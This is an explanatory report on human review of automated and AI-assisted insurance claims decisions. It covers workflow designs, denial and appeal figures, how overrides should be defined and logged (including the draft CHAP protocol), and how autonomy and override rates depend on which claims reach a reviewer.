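# Human overrides in automated insurance claims processing: autonomy rates, error patterns and denial risk

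## How an insurance claim is decided and where software takes part

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss or a service under a policy. Someone has to decide whether the policy covers what happened and how much the insurer owes. This decision, called a determination, can be to pay, pay in part, deny, or ask for more information. Insurers have long used software for parts of this work, from simple database lookups to, more recently, language models that read a medical file and draft a reply. Some claims are paid without any person making a decision. For others, the software proposes a determination, and an employee can change it before it becomes final (a human override).

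An override can stop a system's mistake before it reaches the claimant, and it can leave a record of the mistake. How well it does either depends on the stage at which a person reviews the claim, which varies considerably between insurers and even between claims at the same insurer.

### A motor claim and a health claim

A claim might begin when a driver slides on a wet road into a parked car. In the first step, intake, she reports the accident by phone or app, and the insurer opens a file with the date, the place and her photographs. The insurer then checks eligibility, usually by looking up in a database whether the policy covered that car and driver on that day.

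Establishing the cause of loss takes more judgment. An adjuster, employed by the insurer or an outside firm to investigate and settle claims, works out what happened from the driver's statement, the photographs and perhaps a police report. The adjuster then checks what the policy covers. Collision cover pays for her own car and liability cover for the parked one, but an exclusion can remove either, for instance if she was delivering food for pay and the policy covers only private use. An appraiser or a repair shop estimates the damage, and the insurer subtracts the deductible (the part of the loss she agreed to bear). Meanwhile, software compares the claim with earlier ones for signs of fraud and refers suspicious ones to investigators. The adjuster can pay or deny claims up to a set amount and passes larger ones to someone more senior. A driver who disagrees with the decision can complain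 to the insurer, go to the state regulator or sue.

A health claim often starts before there is any bill. Suppose a doctor wants to operate on a patient's knee and the health plan requires prior authorization, meaning the insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. The doctor's office sends a request with the medical records. Typically a nurse compares the request with written clinical criteria and approves it if it fits, and a physician employed or hired by the insurer takes the harder cases. Insurers send some of this work to outside contractors. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a 2025 report by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues on the staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the US state regulators' joint body, includes an answer from an insurer whose pharmacy benefit manager (a contractor that runs a plan's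 drug coverage) uses machine learning to assess every request but leaves any denial to a human.

After the operation, the hospital submits a claim for payment with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure. These codes serve the same purpose as the adjuster's inquiry into cause in the motor claim. Software checks that the patient was a member, that the hospital belongs to the plan's network, that the bill is not a duplicate and that any required authorization is on file. It then looks up the contract price and calculates the patient's share. A claims examiner may see only the bills that fail one of these checks. If the insurer denies the claim, the patient can appeal to the insurer (an internal appeal) and then, for certain types of claims, to an independent third party (an external appeal).

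Authorization and payment are separate decisions. An insurer can authorize an operation and still deny the hospital's claim because the code on the bill differs from the one it approved. A refused authorization may mean that the operation never happens and no claim is ever filed, while a denied claim leaves somebody with a bill for care already given. Published denial rates often cover only one of the two decisions. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers denied 19% of in-network claims for payment on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual plans. For Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries, KFF reports that insurers denied nearly 8% of prior authorization requests. Because the two rates measure different decisions, comparing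 them does not show which insurers are stricter.

### Rules, scores and language-model agents

The oldest kind of software applies fixed rules, such as "deny if the policy lapsed before the date of loss", and always gives the same answer for the same facts. A rule can produce a wrong answer if its author misread the policy or the record it uses contains an error, but anyone with access can read the rule and see why it applied. Regulators tend to worry less about rules. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), a draft questionnaire for insurance examiners lets them leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the ground that rate filings already provide enough oversight of such models. That reason fits pricing much better than claims, because a rate filing justifies premiums, not the rules an insurer uses to deny claims.

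A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past claims. The score is a number, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent or the likely cost of a repair, and the insurer chooses a threshold that triggers an action. Suppose a human review costs *c*, the claim is for an amount *L*, the model estimates a probability *p* that the insurer does not owe it, and the reviewer catches every such claim. Review then saves the insurer money on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For a $2,000 claim and a $40 review, the threshold is 2%. Models that assess vehicle damage from photographs also belong in this category. *LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making* (Hill, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes the vendor Tractable, which relies mainly on image-recognition networks for vehicle and property damage and uses a separate model to extract text from images.

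Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model is trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, and an agent is a system that lets the model use tools and work through several steps. In Hill and colleagues' design, a central controller splits a request into subtasks, assigns each to a specialized agent and merges the results. On the knee claim, one agent might pull dates and diagnoses from the records, another might find the relevant policy clause, and a third might draft the letter. Unlike a rule's output, the draft may differ each time the system runs on the same claim, and it can read fluently even when it rests on a misreading.

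Trade press reports give some idea of current use, though the figures appear to come from the companies themselves. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Allianz Partners uses AI agents to cut processing time from days to minutes while humans still make the decisions, and that Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI produced over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. That count does not measure accuracy, because an alert is only a suspicion.

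In practice, insurers combine rules, scores and agents. A rule can act on a score, and an agent can fill in the fields that a rule then uses, so a reading error may lead, two steps later, to a denial that looks like the routine result of a rule.

### Four workflow designs

The type of software matters less for overrides than the division of labor around it. Four designs cover most of what insurers describe:

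- Design A: the system denies by rule, and no person looks at the claim first.
- Design B: the system proposes a determination and a human signs it.
- Design C: the system only chooses which claims a human sees.
- Design D: the system may approve alone, but only a human may deny.

Design A suits denials that depend on a field in a form, which are common. Of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for in-network denials in 2024, KFF classes 25% as administrative (such as duplicates, missing information or late filing) and 9% as a missing authorization or referral. Medical necessity, which most clearly needs a clinician's judgment, made up 5%, and the largest category, "other", made up 36%. These categories don't record whether a person or software made the denial, so they show how much design A could be used but not how much it is. Under this design, nobody can override a denial before it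 is issued, and a person gets involved only if the claimant objects.

Design B is what most people mean by a human in the loop. Hill and colleagues cite an early case at Fukoku Mutual, a Japanese life insurer, where IBM's Watson Explorer read medical certificates and calculated payouts. The system replaced as many as 30 claims assessors, but a human still signed off on every claim. Human sign-off is a weak check if the reviewer cannot reject the system's decision, so the NAIC's draft questionnaire, as The Legal 500 summarizes it, has examiners consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse decisions and whether overrides actually happen.

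Under design C, the system formally makes no determination. DeFrain and colleagues report that several health insurers told regulators they were exploring models to pick out claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment for a human to check, and that others already use AI to route claims to examiners. But the choice of which claims to check is consequential, because if the model flags one clinic's bills and passes another's, reviewers will find errors only at the first clinic, however carefully they work.

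One insurer described design D almost exactly, saying its model was meant to approve an authorization or send it to a person, and "NOT to deny authorizations". This seems to be the prevailing pattern for prior authorization, at least as insurers describe themselves. Of the 76 companies that sell individual health policies, DeFrain and colleagues found that 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review requests for approval, and nine to review them for denial. Twenty-nine had it in production for approval and four for denial. If a nurse knows she received a request because the system did not approve it, she already has a hint about how to decide, and for those requests design D can become close to design B.

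One company can use all four arrangements. A motor insurer might deny claims on lapsed policies under A, have adjusters sign repair estimates under B, use a fraud score under C and pay small windscreen claims under D.

### Why a wrong denial is harder to find than a wrong payment

Design D treats approval and denial differently because wrong approvals and wrong denials harm different people. An insurer that pays a claim it did not owe loses the money, at least until it raises premiums. It has the motive and the records to look for such errors, and it employs auditors, fraud investigators and outside firms to find them. In a wrong denial, the insurer refuses a claim that the policy or the law required it to pay, and the claimant bears the loss. The claimant usually has only one file, cannot see how the insurer treated similar cases and may also be dealing with an illness. Claimants are in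 much the same position when they are underpaid, for example because a repair estimate is too low.

Very few claimants appeal. Insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and KFF counts at least 262,982 internal appeals, or roughly three for every thousand denials. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed. At least 5,881 claims went on to external appeal. Many people do not know they can appeal externally. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, only 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

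Most of those 85 million denials may well have been correct, but nobody has published a count of wrong denials. AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, attributes the vast majority to incorrect or incomplete submissions, duplicates, unproven treatments and services outside the plan's benefits, in a statement reprinted in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. An insurer's own account of its reasons doesn't establish that those reasons were right. The federal data also still count a claim as denied if the provider later files a new one and is paid.

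In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials in 2023, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF figures that Carroll (2025) cites. Claimants choose which denials to contest, so neither program's reversal rate can be applied to the denials that nobody appealed.

A rough calculation shows how this affects an insurer's incentives. If an insurer wrongly pays 100 claims of $1,000 each, it loses $100,000 and has good reason to look for those errors. If it wrongly denies 100 claims of the same size and one claimant appeals and wins, it pays $1,000 and keeps $99,000 that it owed. The calculation leaves out fines, lawsuits, resubmitted claims and customers who leave, and people with a strong case probably appeal more often, but the appeal rate would have to be many times higher to close the gap. The 2% review threshold in the earlier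 example was biased in the same way because it was based only on wrong payments.

A denial can harm a claimant in ways beyond the unpaid bill. Carroll also cites a KFF survey in which 26% of patients who had a claim denied reported significant delays in treatment, 24% said they could not get the recommended care, and 24% reported a decline in health. These figures are self-reported and do not separate wrong denials from correct ones.

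### How many insurers use AI

The most widely cited figure is that 84% of US health insurers use AI. It comes from a survey of 93 companies that regulators in 16 states conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, and the NAIC (2025) announced it in May 2025. Insurers had to respond if they collected over $250 million in premiums nationwide or held a significant share of a market in one of those states, so the survey mostly excludes small companies.

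The 84% figure covers a broad range of uses. The question in the NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024) was whether the company currently used AI or machine learning as the survey defined it, and 78 companies said yes. Use in any part of the business counted, including marketing, and so did generalized linear models, a family of regression methods that insurers used long before anyone called them AI. Scorecards that map a customer's characteristics to a decision by fixed rule did not count. Press accounts have described the figure more narrowly. For example, IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports that 84% of health insurers use AI "for sensitive processes".

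The report by DeFrain and colleagues has better figures for claims, with 31 of the 93 companies (a third) using AI in production for claims adjudication and 18 for prior authorization. The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 62% for claims adjudication. That matches 31 divided by the 50 companies that already ran such models or planned to, which leaves out the 43 that answered "not applicable".

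AI use in health insurance is hard to compare with use in other lines. Humphreys reports that 92% of health insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, compared with 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. But the motor and home surveys left out generalized linear models, and the motor results are from 2022.

In a newer but narrower survey, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2026) asked 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Of these insurers, 65% had implemented it and another 23% planned to within three years, though most applications were still at the proof-of-concept stage (DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, 2026). About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from documents or supporting decisions.

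None of these adoption figures gives the autonomy rate, the share of claims that reach a final determination with no human decision. The closest figure comes from the NAIC survey, in which regulators asked each company what percentage of its algorithms ran with no human intervention. In the answers that DeFrain and colleagues tabulate, 54 of 84 companies answered 0%, 21 answered 5%, and two answered 75%. These percentages count algorithms rather than claims, and a single automated algorithm can handle most of a company's claims. One respondent raised this problem, asking "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The survey's definition of AI also left out fixed rules, so an insurer that runs design A on a large scale could have answered 0% in good faith.

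## What counts as an override and how it is recorded

An override rate has the same weakness as the autonomy figures in the NAIC survey: it depends on what each insurer decided to count. A change made before the determination is final counts as an override even if it changes only the insurer's stated reasons and not the payment, because a claimant who wants to contest a denial has to answer those reasons.

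A substituting override changes the decision or the amount, while a refining override keeps the decision and changes its explanation or supporting detail. Suppose the software proposes denying a homeowner's claim for water damage to his kitchen because the policy excludes slow leaks. If the adjuster finds that a hose burst and pays the claim, she has made a substituting override. If she keeps the denial and only corrects the letter's account of where the water came from, she has made a refining override.

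### Events that resemble an override

When an adjuster passes a claim to a senior colleague without deciding it, the adjuster has escalated the claim. Any override comes later, when the colleague decides. The software can also abstain by not proposing a determination, which leaves the human nothing to override. If an insurer counted abstentions as overrides, a system that handed doubtful claims to humans would look worse than one that guessed.

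A request for documents is harder to classify because it is itself a determination an insurer can make. If the software proposes to deny the kitchen claim and the adjuster asks for a plumber's report instead, she has made a substituting override. If the software proposed the request and she sends it, she has agreed. If she puts the file aside until Thursday, she has changed nothing yet. Hospital software sometimes records such delays separately from overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, published in 2025, covers 1,243 appearances of an alert about blood pressure treatment. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them and postponed another 14.6% to the next visit, so counting postponements as overrides would have raised the override rate to about 74%.

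Audit corrections and reversals on appeal come after the determination is final. They may expose the same mistake that an override would have corrected, but only after the claimant has received the wrong decision. An insurer that counts them as overrides overstates how often its reviewers corrected errors before the determination was final.

Other fields classify these actions differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives air traffic controllers separate options to accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, seek verification, disable the function or escalate. Under that scheme, changing a proposed payment from $5,000 to $5,400 would probably count as a modification and be excluded from the override rate. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as three separate powers, each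 of which a system must offer.

In research on drug alerts, "override" has almost the opposite meaning. A doctor orders a drug, the software issues a warning, and the doctor overrides it by going ahead with the order. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found override rates between 46% and 96% for such alerts. A claims department shouldn't base its expectations on those rates, because in claims processing the software makes the first recommendation, which stands if the reviewer does nothing.

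### Four difficult cases

Sometimes an adjuster accepts a denial and changes only the letter. Replacing the exclusion for slow leaks with one for poor maintenance, for example, is a refining override. The payment is still zero, but the change matters because the homeowner has to prove something different on appeal. Correcting a misspelled street name affects neither the reasons nor the supporting detail, so the insurer can log it as an edit and leave it out of the override count.

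Raising a $5,000 payment by 2% is a substituting override because the claimant receives a different sum. A 2% shortfall on 10,000 claims of that size comes to $1 million and may well have a single cause, such as an outdated price list. But a rate that counts such small changes together with reversed denials exaggerates how often the system makes serious errors. The insurer does better to record every change with its size and choose a cut-off when it analyzes the data.

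An override requires the adjuster to have seen the software's proposal. If she writes down "pay" before learning that the software proposed a denial, she has disagreed independently. This is a better test of the software than an ordinary override, because the proposal could not have influenced her. If she keeps her answer after seeing the proposal, she overrides it. If she switches to a denial, the record will show only that she accepted the proposal, unless it also includes her first answer.

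When new evidence arrives after the software makes a proposal, the adjuster's agreement or override can be a poor guide to whether the proposal was sound. Suppose the software proposes to pay the kitchen claim on thin proof and the adjuster has doubts, but she agrees the next day when a plumber's report confirms the burst hose. Her agreement is not an override, but it is weak evidence that the proposal was sound when the software made it. If the software had instead proposed a denial for lack of proof and the report led her to pay, that would be a substituting override, even though denial may have been the best decision based on the original file.

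Singh and colleagues treat overrides of this last kind as a separate category. Their framework, developed at the company Altitude for clinical recommendations, separates cases where the clinician has information the system lacked from real disagreement over the same facts. The other sources of disagreement are a shortage of time or staff, an institutional rule that takes precedence, and the clinician's own lack of skill or confidence. Most of these categories also apply to claims. An adjuster may reject a sound proposal because company policy requires an inspection first, or because she has never handled a large water loss. Neither override shows that the software was wrong. Singh and colleagues say that validation of the framework's predictions is still under way.

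### The fields a record needs

Many review systems keep far less than this analysis would require. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes reviewers at large health plans who study the complex cases, check the lower-risk ones for irregularities and approve the whole batch. The system then stores a name and a timestamp. Knight wrote the article for the vendor CureIS Healthcare and gives no data for her claim that few plans can reconstruct an old decision, but the difficulty she describes is real. Suppose a plan denies a claim in March, changes its rule in June and faces a dispute in September. If it kept only the reviewer's approval, it can cite the current rule but can't show which rule it applied in March. The name and timestamp show that someone using that login approved the batch, but not what the software proposed or which claims the reviewer opened.

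A usable record starts with the software's unedited proposal. If the final version overwrites it, every override disappears and the software appears never to have needed correcting. The record also needs the evidence on file when the software made the proposal, the documents the reviewer opened, and the policy wording in force on the date of loss. Without them, an analyst cannot tell whether the software misread a document or never received it.

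The record should also include the versions of the model and the rules. Otherwise an insurer that updates its model in May cannot tell whether a later fall in overrides came from the update or from easier claims. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a log with no link to the system's version as a gap because nobody can then reproduce the output. If the software gives a confidence score with each proposal, the insurer should record that as well, to check whether proposals scored at 0.9 are wrong less often than those scored at 0.6.

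On the human side, the record needs the reviewer's decision and how it differs from the proposal, item by item. A bare rejection doesn't show what the reviewer would have preferred, which is why Singh and colleagues regard a modified recommendation as more informative than a simple yes or no. The record also needs a reason code or a written note. Without one, a later reader can't tell whether an adjuster took $450 off an estimate because the damage was old or because the contractor charged too much.

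Review time is a crude measure because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. Very short times are the most useful. A reviewer who approves 300 proposals in ten minutes has spent an average of two seconds on each, so the insurer can learn very little about the proposals from her approvals.

The reviewer's role and experience affect how to interpret an override. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a heart drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's results and accepts. A nurse practitioner declines because he has never started that drug on his own, and a third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of recommendations. Two of the three accepted, but only the experienced doctor evaluated the recommendation.

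The last field is the final outcome, including any appeal, audit or reopened claim. The outcome may arrive months later, so the record needs an identifier that links it to the original proposal. Without an outcome, the record shows that a person overrode the software's proposal but not whether the override was correct.

### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a format for software to record work that people and AI agents share, and it covers most of these fields. The paper is a working draft, version 0.2, from June 2026. Its authors work for Brightbeam AI, which has published two software implementations that pass the same set of tests. The draft is a specification, so it offers no evidence about how the format performs in an insurance company, and it lists empirical evaluation as future work.

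Under CHAP, every event on a claim passes through a server called the coordinator. When an agent submits a draft or a person makes a decision, the coordinator checks that the sender is authorized to do so. It then updates the claim and adds an entry to a log in a single step, so no change takes effect without an entry. The log is append-only, so staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

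Each entry can also carry a hash (a short code computed from the content) of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in the next one. The simplest version of CHAP doesn't require these links, so an insurer that uses it has to trust whoever runs the server. The CHAP paper also advises keeping sensitive material outside the log and storing only a reference and a hash. An insurer could then delete the medical records for a claim and leave the log intact.

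CHAP stores each override as a separate record. The record contains a reference to the original draft and a list of typed changes, each with an operation such as "add" or "replace", a location in the document and the new content. The reviewer adds a rationale, short tags and references to the policies they applied. Agents can abstain by declaring a category, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, which distinguishes an abstention from a crash or a timeout.

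The optional field *intent_preserved* corresponds roughly to the difference between refining and substituting overrides. A reviewer sets it to true if she kept the underlying decision and to false if she replaced it. Shahid and colleagues do not define the field further. An adjuster who cuts a payment by 2% could reasonably think she preserved the decision to pay, so an insurer that wants consistent data has to write its own rule for changes to payment amounts.

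*chap-ag2*, a later software package that connects CHAP to a toolkit for building agents, can log decisions that people made in another interface. It marks those overrides as refining unless the programmer specifies otherwise. If an insurer kept this default, an adjuster's change from denial to payment would be logged as an improvement in wording. In the package's first worked example, a reviewer cuts a refund from $100 to $50, and the code doesn't specify the type of override. The package does attach a warning label to decisions it imports this way, because the log contains no signature from the reviewer and no record of what they saw.

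With records in this form, an insurer can group overrides by model version, type of task, policy clause, reviewer role or tag. Shahid and colleagues give the example of an agent that drafts explanations of coverage. Many refining overrides around one clause may mean that the agent reaches the right decision but explains it badly, perhaps because of an unclear template. Many substituting overrides suggest that the agent gets the decision wrong, because the policy is ambiguous or the agent has too little context. Suppose the software cites the slow-leak exclusion in 400 proposed denials, and adjusters rewrite the explanation in 80 cases and pay the claim in 12. The refining rate is 20% and the substituting rate is 3%, which suggests reviewing the explanations before the decisions. To calculate these rates, the insurer must also record the proposals that adjusters approve unchanged.

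The paper warns against assuming that overrides are correct, since reviewers can be rushed, biased, inconsistent or bound by local habits. In the example, adjusters disagreed with the software 3% of the time, but the share of wrong denials could be higher or lower.

CHAP's appendix includes an invented motor claim. A claimant reporting a collision to a UK insurer mentions that they were on the way to their mother's funeral. The agent flags the bereavement, which sends the claim to a senior handler within four hours, whatever its size. The handler removes from the settlement some pre-existing damage that the agent had misclassified, and applies the firm's policy on vulnerable customers. When the regulator visits a year later, staff replay the log to show when the agent raised the flag, who decided and why. Such a record is much more useful than a name and a timestamp. But the handler made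 the two changes for unrelated reasons, and CHAP's sample override record has one rationale for the whole list of changes. An insurer that wants a reason for each change would have to add a field or log two overrides.

In another invented case, a regulator examines a wealth-management firm's past advice, including that of an adviser who has left. The firm searches its log for her approvals and uses the version field to group them by the advice rules in force at the time. According to the rationale in the sample approval, the adviser accepted the software's proposal "with one adjustment", a cut in the emerging-markets share from 12% to 9%. That is a substituting override, but the log records it as an approval, so any override rate computed from the log would omit it.

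### A sample record for a water-damage claim

The record below is an invented example for the kitchen claim. It uses CHAP's difference, tags and *intent_preserved* field, and adds entries for time spent, documents opened and later outcomes, which CHAP's sample override record lacks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and proposal | Claim W-2041, first proposal, March 17, 2026, 16:40 |
| System's proposal | Deny, pay $0. Reason: slow leak, excluded under clause 4(c) |
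| Evidence at the time of the proposal | Claimant's statement; nine photographs; contractor's estimate of $6,850, which mentions old staining under the sink |
| Evidence that arrived later | Plumber's report, March 18, 09:15: supply hose burst |
| Documents the reviewer opened | Photographs, estimate, plumber's report |
| Policy wording | 2025 homeowner form. Clause 2(a) covers a sudden escape of water; clause 4(c) excludes leaks that last 14 days or more |
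| Versions | Claims model 3.2; coverage rules 118 |
| Confidence | 0.81 that clause 4(c) applies |
| Reviewer | Property adjuster, six years' experience, authority up to $10,000 |
| Time spent | March 18, 14:03 to 14:22 (19 minutes with the file open) |
| Human decision | Pay in part: $6,850 − $450 for the cabinet base − $1,000 deductible = $5,400 |
| Difference | Replace "deny" with "pay in part"; replace $0 with $5,400; replace clause 4(c) with clause 2(a); add a $450 deduction for the cabinet base |
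| Type | Substituting (*intent_preserved*: false) |
| Reason codes | Decision: new evidence. Cabinet base: earlier damage |
| Free text | Hose burst on March 12. The old stain comes from a 2023 leak, since repaired, and affects only the cabinet base. |
| Outcome | June 2: no appeal or complaint. September 9: an auditor drew the claim at random and agreed with the payment |

The arrival times show that the software never had the plumber's report, which settled the cause, so the denial is not clearly a software error. An analyst who saw only that the denial became a payment would count it as one. The software did treat an old stain as a sign of a slow leak, though, and the insurer could test how much that mattered by running model 3.2 again with the report in the file.

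### How reason codes spoil the data

Reason codes are the easiest part of an override record to collect badly. The best figures come from hospitals, where the software and the work differ from those in insurance but the menus are similar. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.23 million drug alerts that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode between June 2015 and December 2017. The software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu, but they selected none for 37.7% of the alerts. For another 43.4% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, so about four in five records don't explain the override. Doctors entered free text only 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

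Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample took similar numbers from most types of alert, so this share does not describe all 4.23 million. The reviewers approved 32 of 37 overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but only 16 of 37 for one type of allergy alert. They needed the patients' records because a code like "Physician Approved Override" doesn't show whether an override was appropriate or dangerous.

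More specific menus can also fail to record whether the alert was right. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of 496 overridden alerts about drug interactions, the most common code was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. That code describes only what the doctor planned to do next. Doctors chose "other" in 19.7% of cases and wrote an explanation in only 3.6%. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides, or 32%, inappropriate.

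A claims menu would be more useful if each code pointed to a different fault, such as a missing document, a misread document, the wrong clause, a wrong price or evidence that arrived later. It also needs a "no reason given" option, because adjusters who have to choose a reason will tend to pick whichever one closes the file fastest. Even then, the menu will miss some causes. Singh and colleagues point out that clinicians do not label their own overrides as the result of limited skill, and adjusters are unlikely to do so either.

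A compulsory field also discourages overrides if accepting a proposal takes one click and overriding it takes a code and a paragraph. Shahid and colleagues list this among the protocol's open problems, noting that structured review could overburden reviewers or encourage mechanical approval. An insurer could reduce the imbalance by asking for a reason on a small random share of approvals too, which would give it some information about why reviewers agree.

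## What autonomy rates measure and how they have changed

Overrides can be recorded only for claims that a person reviews. As insurers let software settle more claims alone, the reviewed claims become a smaller and less typical share of the total, so an override rate is hard to interpret without the autonomy rate, which is the share of claims with no human decision. Insurers usually call the autonomy rate straight-through processing or auto-adjudication, and they often quote it without saying which claims they counted.

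### One month of claims, counted five ways

Suppose a home insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month. Its rules let the software settle small claims with no injury and no sign of fraud, and 4,000 claims qualify. The software pays 2,400 of them and passes the other 1,600 to adjusters, who also handle the 6,000 that did not qualify. The adjusters approve 5,600 claims and deny 2,000. On 500 of the claims that the software paid, an employee helped without making the decision, for example by typing in an invoice number from a blurred photograph. The software's payments average $300 and the adjusters' payments average $4,000.

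| What the insurer counts | Calculation | Autonomy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims | 2,400 of 4,000 | 60% |
| Approved claims | 2,400 of 8,000 | 30% |
| All claims | 2,400 of 10,000 | 24% |
| All claims, with any employee involvement ruled out | 1,900 of 10,000 | 19% |
| Money paid | $0.72 million of $23.12 million | 3% |

The 60% rate measures the software's performance only on claims the insurer allows it to handle, and the insurer can change which claims are eligible at any time. If it makes the 1,000 hardest claims ineligible, and the software had been paying only 100 of them, the rate among eligible claims rises to 77% (2,300 of 3,000), while the rate among all claims falls to 23%.

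An overall rate also mixes approvals with denials. This insurer follows design D, in which software may approve alone but only a human may deny, so its autonomy rate is 30% for approvals and zero for denials. Another insurer with the same 10,000 claims might have software issue all 2,000 denials by rule and approve only 400 claims alone. Its overall rate would also be 24%, but no person would have looked at the claims it denied.

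Typing in an invoice number is not a decision, so the 500 claims still count as autonomous under the definition above. Approving a batch of 300 proposals without opening any of them formally counts as 300 human decisions, and an insurer that works this way has an autonomy rate of zero. Fukoku Mutual, a Japanese insurer where a person signed off on every claim, also had a rate of zero, but Hill and colleagues report that its software still raised productivity by 30%. An insurer with a rate of zero can therefore automate much of its claims work and give each claim little human scrutiny.

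Human checks made before payment can lower the autonomy rate. If the home insurer pulled 5% of the software's 2,400 approvals for human review before payment, its overall rate would drop from 24% to 22.8%. Reviewing the same claims a week after payment would leave the rate at 24%. The rate also depends on when claims are counted. Software closes its claims in minutes, while adjusters may need weeks, so a count of claims closed in the first month after a launch will include nearly all the automated claims and few of the others.

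### How the mix of claims moves the rate

The overall rate is a weighted average. If *w* is each claim type's share of the volume and *a* is the autonomy rate within that type, then

A = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Suppose the software settles 60% of small claims and 10% of all others. If small claims make up half the volume, the autonomy rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%. If they grow to 70% of the volume, the rate rises to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, without any change in the software.

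The software and the mix of claims often change together, but an insurer with data by claim type can separate their effects. To find the effect of the mix, it multiplies the change in each type's share of claims by that type's average autonomy rate over the two periods, then adds the results. To find the effect of better software (or looser rules), it multiplies the change in each type's autonomy rate by that type's average share and again adds the results. Suppose small claims grow from 50% to 70% of volume while their autonomy rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the rate for other claims stays at 10%. The overall rate rises from 35% to 52%. The change in mix accounts for 0.2 × 65 − 0.2 × 10 = 11 percentage points of that rise, and the higher rate on small claims accounts for 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

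The overall rate can even rise while autonomy falls on every type of claim. If the volume shifted in the same way but autonomy rates fell to 55% on small claims and 8% on the others, the overall rate would still rise from 35% to about 41%.

Ordinary events can change an insurer's autonomy rate by changing its mix of claims. An insurer that starts selling phone cover adds thousands of small claims. One that raises its deductible from $250 to $1,000 loses many small claims, because customers would gain nothing by filing them, and its autonomy rate falls. A hailstorm can lower the rate for a month by adding many claims for damaged roofs. A year-to-year change in the company-wide rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the software has improved.

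### Why overrides rise when easy claims skip review

Greater autonomy changes the override rate because it changes which claims reviewers see. Suppose software proposes a decision on each of 10,000 claims, and a human reviews them all. The software is wrong on 2% of the 8,000 easy claims (160 errors) and 20% of the 2,000 hard ones (400 errors). If reviewers catch every error and change nothing else, they override 560 proposals, a rate of 5.6%.

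Now the insurer lets the software settle the easy claims alone. Reviewers see only the 2,000 hard ones and still make 400 overrides, so the override rate is 20%. The autonomy rate has risen from zero to 80%. The software makes as many mistakes as before, but 160 of them now reach claimants without review.

The override rate rose almost fourfold while the number of overrides fell by 29%, from 560 to 400, but neither change means that the software became worse or better. The override rate can rise even when the software improves. If the error rate on hard claims fell to 15% in the same month, the override rate would still nearly triple, from 5.6% to 15%.

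Automation also saves a smaller share of reviewers' work than the autonomy rate, because the automated claims are the easier ones. If an easy claim takes a reviewer 5 minutes and a hard one takes 40, 8,000 easy claims take 40,000 minutes and 2,000 hard ones take 80,000. Automating the easy claims, 80% of the total, therefore removes only a third of the reviewers' work.

An insurer comparing override rates over time therefore has to hold the claim type fixed, or at least publish the autonomy rate alongside them. It also has to keep reviewing some of the claims the software settles. A 5% random sample of the easy claims would give reviewers 400 more files, and they could expect to find about eight errors in them. Including these extra reviews would lower the override rate again, to 17%, so the insurer should count sampled claims separately.

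### From shadow running to production

Insurers rarely need to hand claims over to software all at once, and the draft protocol CHAP describes a sequence of three modes. In shadow mode, the software logs its proposed decisions, but nobody acts on them. Adjusters decide the claims independently, and the insurer later compares their decisions with the software's. High agreement means only that the software decides much as the adjusters do, including where they are wrong.

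In trial mode, the output can be delivered, but a person reviews every result, and this is where overrides in the proper sense begin. In production, Shahid and colleagues have the organization set a policy for which results a person reviews. If people finish their reviews before decisions become final, the autonomy rate is zero in the first two modes, however good the software is, and starts to rise only when the insurer moves to production.

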